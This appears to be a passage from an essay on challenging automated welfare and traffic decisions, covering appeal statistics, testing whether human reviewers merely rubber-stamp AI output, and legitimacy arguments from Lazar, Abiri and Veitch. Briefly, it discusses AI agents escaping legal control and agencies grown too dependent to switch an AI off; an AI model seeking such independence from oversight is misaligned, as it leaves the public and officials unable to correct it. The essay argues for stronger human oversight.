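Appellants win 58 per cent of the time, although only 10 per cent of the refusals were mistaken. The appeal statistics do not include the 7,500 households that lose money they were entitled to and do not appeal. The ministry can find such mistakes by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 78 mistakes.

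Winning a challenge may not be enough either. CK obtained a final decision in her favour from an Austrian court in October 2019. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, but the city refused, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough, although the firm had told her nothing more since the decision. The EU ruling came more than five years after she had won, and the Vienna court then still had to apply it, a delay that very few people would persist through over a phone contract.

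### Cost, delay and rubber stamps

At three hours each, human review of the 4,300 appeals in the example would take 12,900 hours, or about eight full-time caseworkers, which is modest for a programme that refuses 100,000 claims. Officials may object that review would use up the savings from automation, and it would become expensive if appealing were effortless. If every refused household had an AI assistant write its appeal, the ministry would need almost 190 caseworkers.

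The ministry could reduce the work by handling the three kinds of challenge differently. Ana could correct the lodger's rent online, upload her bank statement and have the program recalculate. If 600 households complain about teenagers' wages, one official can settle the question for all of them. Caseworkers would then have more time for disputes that depend on judgement, such as whether someone who spent months nursing a parent in another town still lived in the city.

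Delay is harder to fix because rent falls due during the review. A ministry that wants to stop an existing benefit can keep paying it until the review ends, as American welfare agencies generally must until they have held a hearing. For a new claim, it could make provisional payments to anyone who would qualify if their account of the facts were true. It would not get all of this money back. Some decisions have to take effect before the review, such as suspending the licence of a bus driver who may be going blind.

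The most serious objection is that reviewers will simply approve whatever the computer decided. A reviewer who handles 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. If reviewers uphold 97 per cent of decisions, the program may be excellent, or the reviewers may not be reading the files. The ministry can find out by mixing in made-up files that contain known mistakes. If reviewers catch 20 out of 100, their approval is very little evidence that a decision is correct.

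It would also help if reviewers recorded their own answers before seeing the program's, at least for a sample of files. They need the authority to overturn a decision, access to the evidence, and managers who do not mark them down as slow when they disagree with the program. A second AI model could check far more files than people can, but it may miss the same errors as the first, so it should be tested on the same planted mistakes.

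### Lazar: explanations for the whole public

Explanations are useful to people who want a different result, but the philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that those who govern by algorithm owe explanations even when their decisions are good. In his view, good results are not enough to justify power over other people. The right people must also hold that power, and they must follow proper procedures. The public must be able to tell whether these conditions are met, and it cannot do so if those in power are unable to explain how they decide, including how their software works. The explanation has to be good enough for a reasonable person to determine whether they are governed legitimately.

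On this view, Ana's neighbour, who has never claimed a benefit, is also entitled to know how the ministry decides. She needs to know what the whole system favours, who approved it and what limits they set, so an explanation of one refusal would not be enough.

A judge can answer questions and has to give reasons that a higher court can compare with the law and with the judge's other decisions. This answers the common objection that human officials are opaque too, since nobody can inspect a judge's brain. Most people would never read an explanation of a benefits model, but it is still useful as long as journalists, opposition politicians and welfare lawyers can read it and tell everyone else what they find.

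### Abiri: public authorship and a credible second look

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) draws on Lazar but asks what leads people to accept a system's authority. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully. Social media companies gave people easy new ways to speak and organise, but still faced a crisis because the public asked why a few firms should set the rules. A very accurate benefits model could meet the same resistance.

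Abiri's first remedy is public authorship. A body that people already recognise as a lawmaker, such as a legislature, would adopt the rules that govern an AI system, publish its reasons and revise the rules on a schedule. A panel of randomly chosen citizens might hear from both sides and make proposals, and the lawmakers would have to adopt them or justify their refusal. Engineers could then translate the public rules into the model's instructions and audit its behaviour against them.

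The other remedy is a credible review for people who object to a decision. They need a simple way to file a challenge, an impartial reviewer working to a deadline, and redress that repairs the harm and helps the agency learn. Abiri adds that silence should not count as a refusal. Reviewers should have guaranteed access to the material they need, including information about the model. The agency should also keep a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rules that changed as a result.

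The register and a right to petition would let Ana pursue her complaint about the cut-off. If the register showed that 900 households had missed out by less than $500, they could petition together for a gradual reduction, and the ministry would have to answer. It could still refuse because of the cost, but it would have to publish that cost, and voters could decide whether they agreed.

Abiri warns that appeals can end up being just for show. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, has made those decisions more transparent. But Abiri cites research by Evelyn Douek on how relying on Meta can limit the board's independence, access to data and effect on policy. Reviewers should be able to choose cases without relying on the organisation they review.

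Trying to make people see a system as legitimate also carries a risk. Abiri cites an experiment in China in which orderly legal procedure, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made people see even online censorship as more legitimate. A government could therefore gain acceptance with a well-presented rulebook without changing anything else. The number of mistakes a review system corrects and rules it improves is a safer measure of its success than surveys of public trust.

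Abiri would accept substitutes where nobody can explain individual decisions: stable principles for the whole system, short letters giving reasons for the most important decisions, and a predictable way to get a decision reviewed. These may be enough for a feed that ranks posts, but they are much less convincing when someone loses their rent money. If the ministry does not know why its model refused Ana's claim, a letter about what the model is generally meant to do gives her nothing to dispute, and a reviewer would have to decide the claim from the beginning.

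### When only the AI can follow the reasons

A rule can be clear even when no human can understand its justification, as in the earlier example of an AI's ban on left turns. A driver can still dispute a fine by proving that she turned right, or that the ban applied only to lorries. But if she objects to the ban itself, officials do not know whether her objection is valid.

Some scholars think such systems could escape legal control altogether. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that an autonomous AI is not a legal person and does not respond to sanctions, so calling its actions legal or illegal is a category mistake. One of Veitch's examples is software agents that control their own money on decentralised networks, beyond the reach of any government. The argument is weaker when a ministry runs the AI, because a court can cancel the driver's fine and order the ministry to take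 down the sign without punishing the AI or understanding it. Veitch's point about dependence is stronger. If nobody at the ministry can manage traffic without the AI any more, the ministry may be unable to obey an order to switch it off.

Reviewers who cannot follow the AI's reasons for a rule can still test whether the rule works. Suppose the AI wants to ban left turns at 400 similar junctions and predicts that this will reduce accidents by 10 per cent. The ministry could introduce the ban at 200 of them, chosen at random. If each junction normally has five accidents a year, the expected totals for the year are 1,000 accidents at the junctions without the ban and, if the prediction is right, 900 at those with it. If accidents are independent, chance alone would typically change the difference between the groups by about 44 (the square root of 1,900). A gap of 100 after one year would be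 reasonable evidence that the ban works.

Reviewers can also ask for a justification that is easier to check than to find. Solving a hard sudoku takes a long time, but anyone can check the finished grid. Similarly, the AI might have to break its argument into small steps that people or independently written software can verify. This works much better for calculations than for value judgements. No chain of steps can prove that saving a minute for 10,000 drivers is worth a longer walk for 50 schoolchildren. The ministry should have to state what the rule is for and who bears the burden, and elected representatives should decide whether the trade-off is fair.

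An agency could also ask a separately developed AI to argue against the rule. That might expose errors that no official would have found, but if the two systems disagree in terms nobody understands, the reviewers still cannot judge the rule. The burden of proof then matters a great deal. If a rule lapses unless the ministry can show that it works, the driver does not have to refute an argument she cannot read. Where possible, an unexplained rule should also forbid an action rather than require one, since a driver who cannot turn left can take another street.

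None of this helps much with rare disasters. Suppose the AI wants to close a bridge permanently because it sees a 1 per cent chance of collapse over the next 50 years, for reasons that engineers cannot follow. They would learn almost nothing from a trial, and the AI's good record on ordinary accidents would be weak evidence about bridges. The legislature could close the bridge for a year, compensate the people who rely on it and use the time to look for evidence that engineers can assess. If it finds none, it should vote each year on whether to keep the bridge closed, because the decision then depends on how far to trust the AI, and the AI should not decide that itself.
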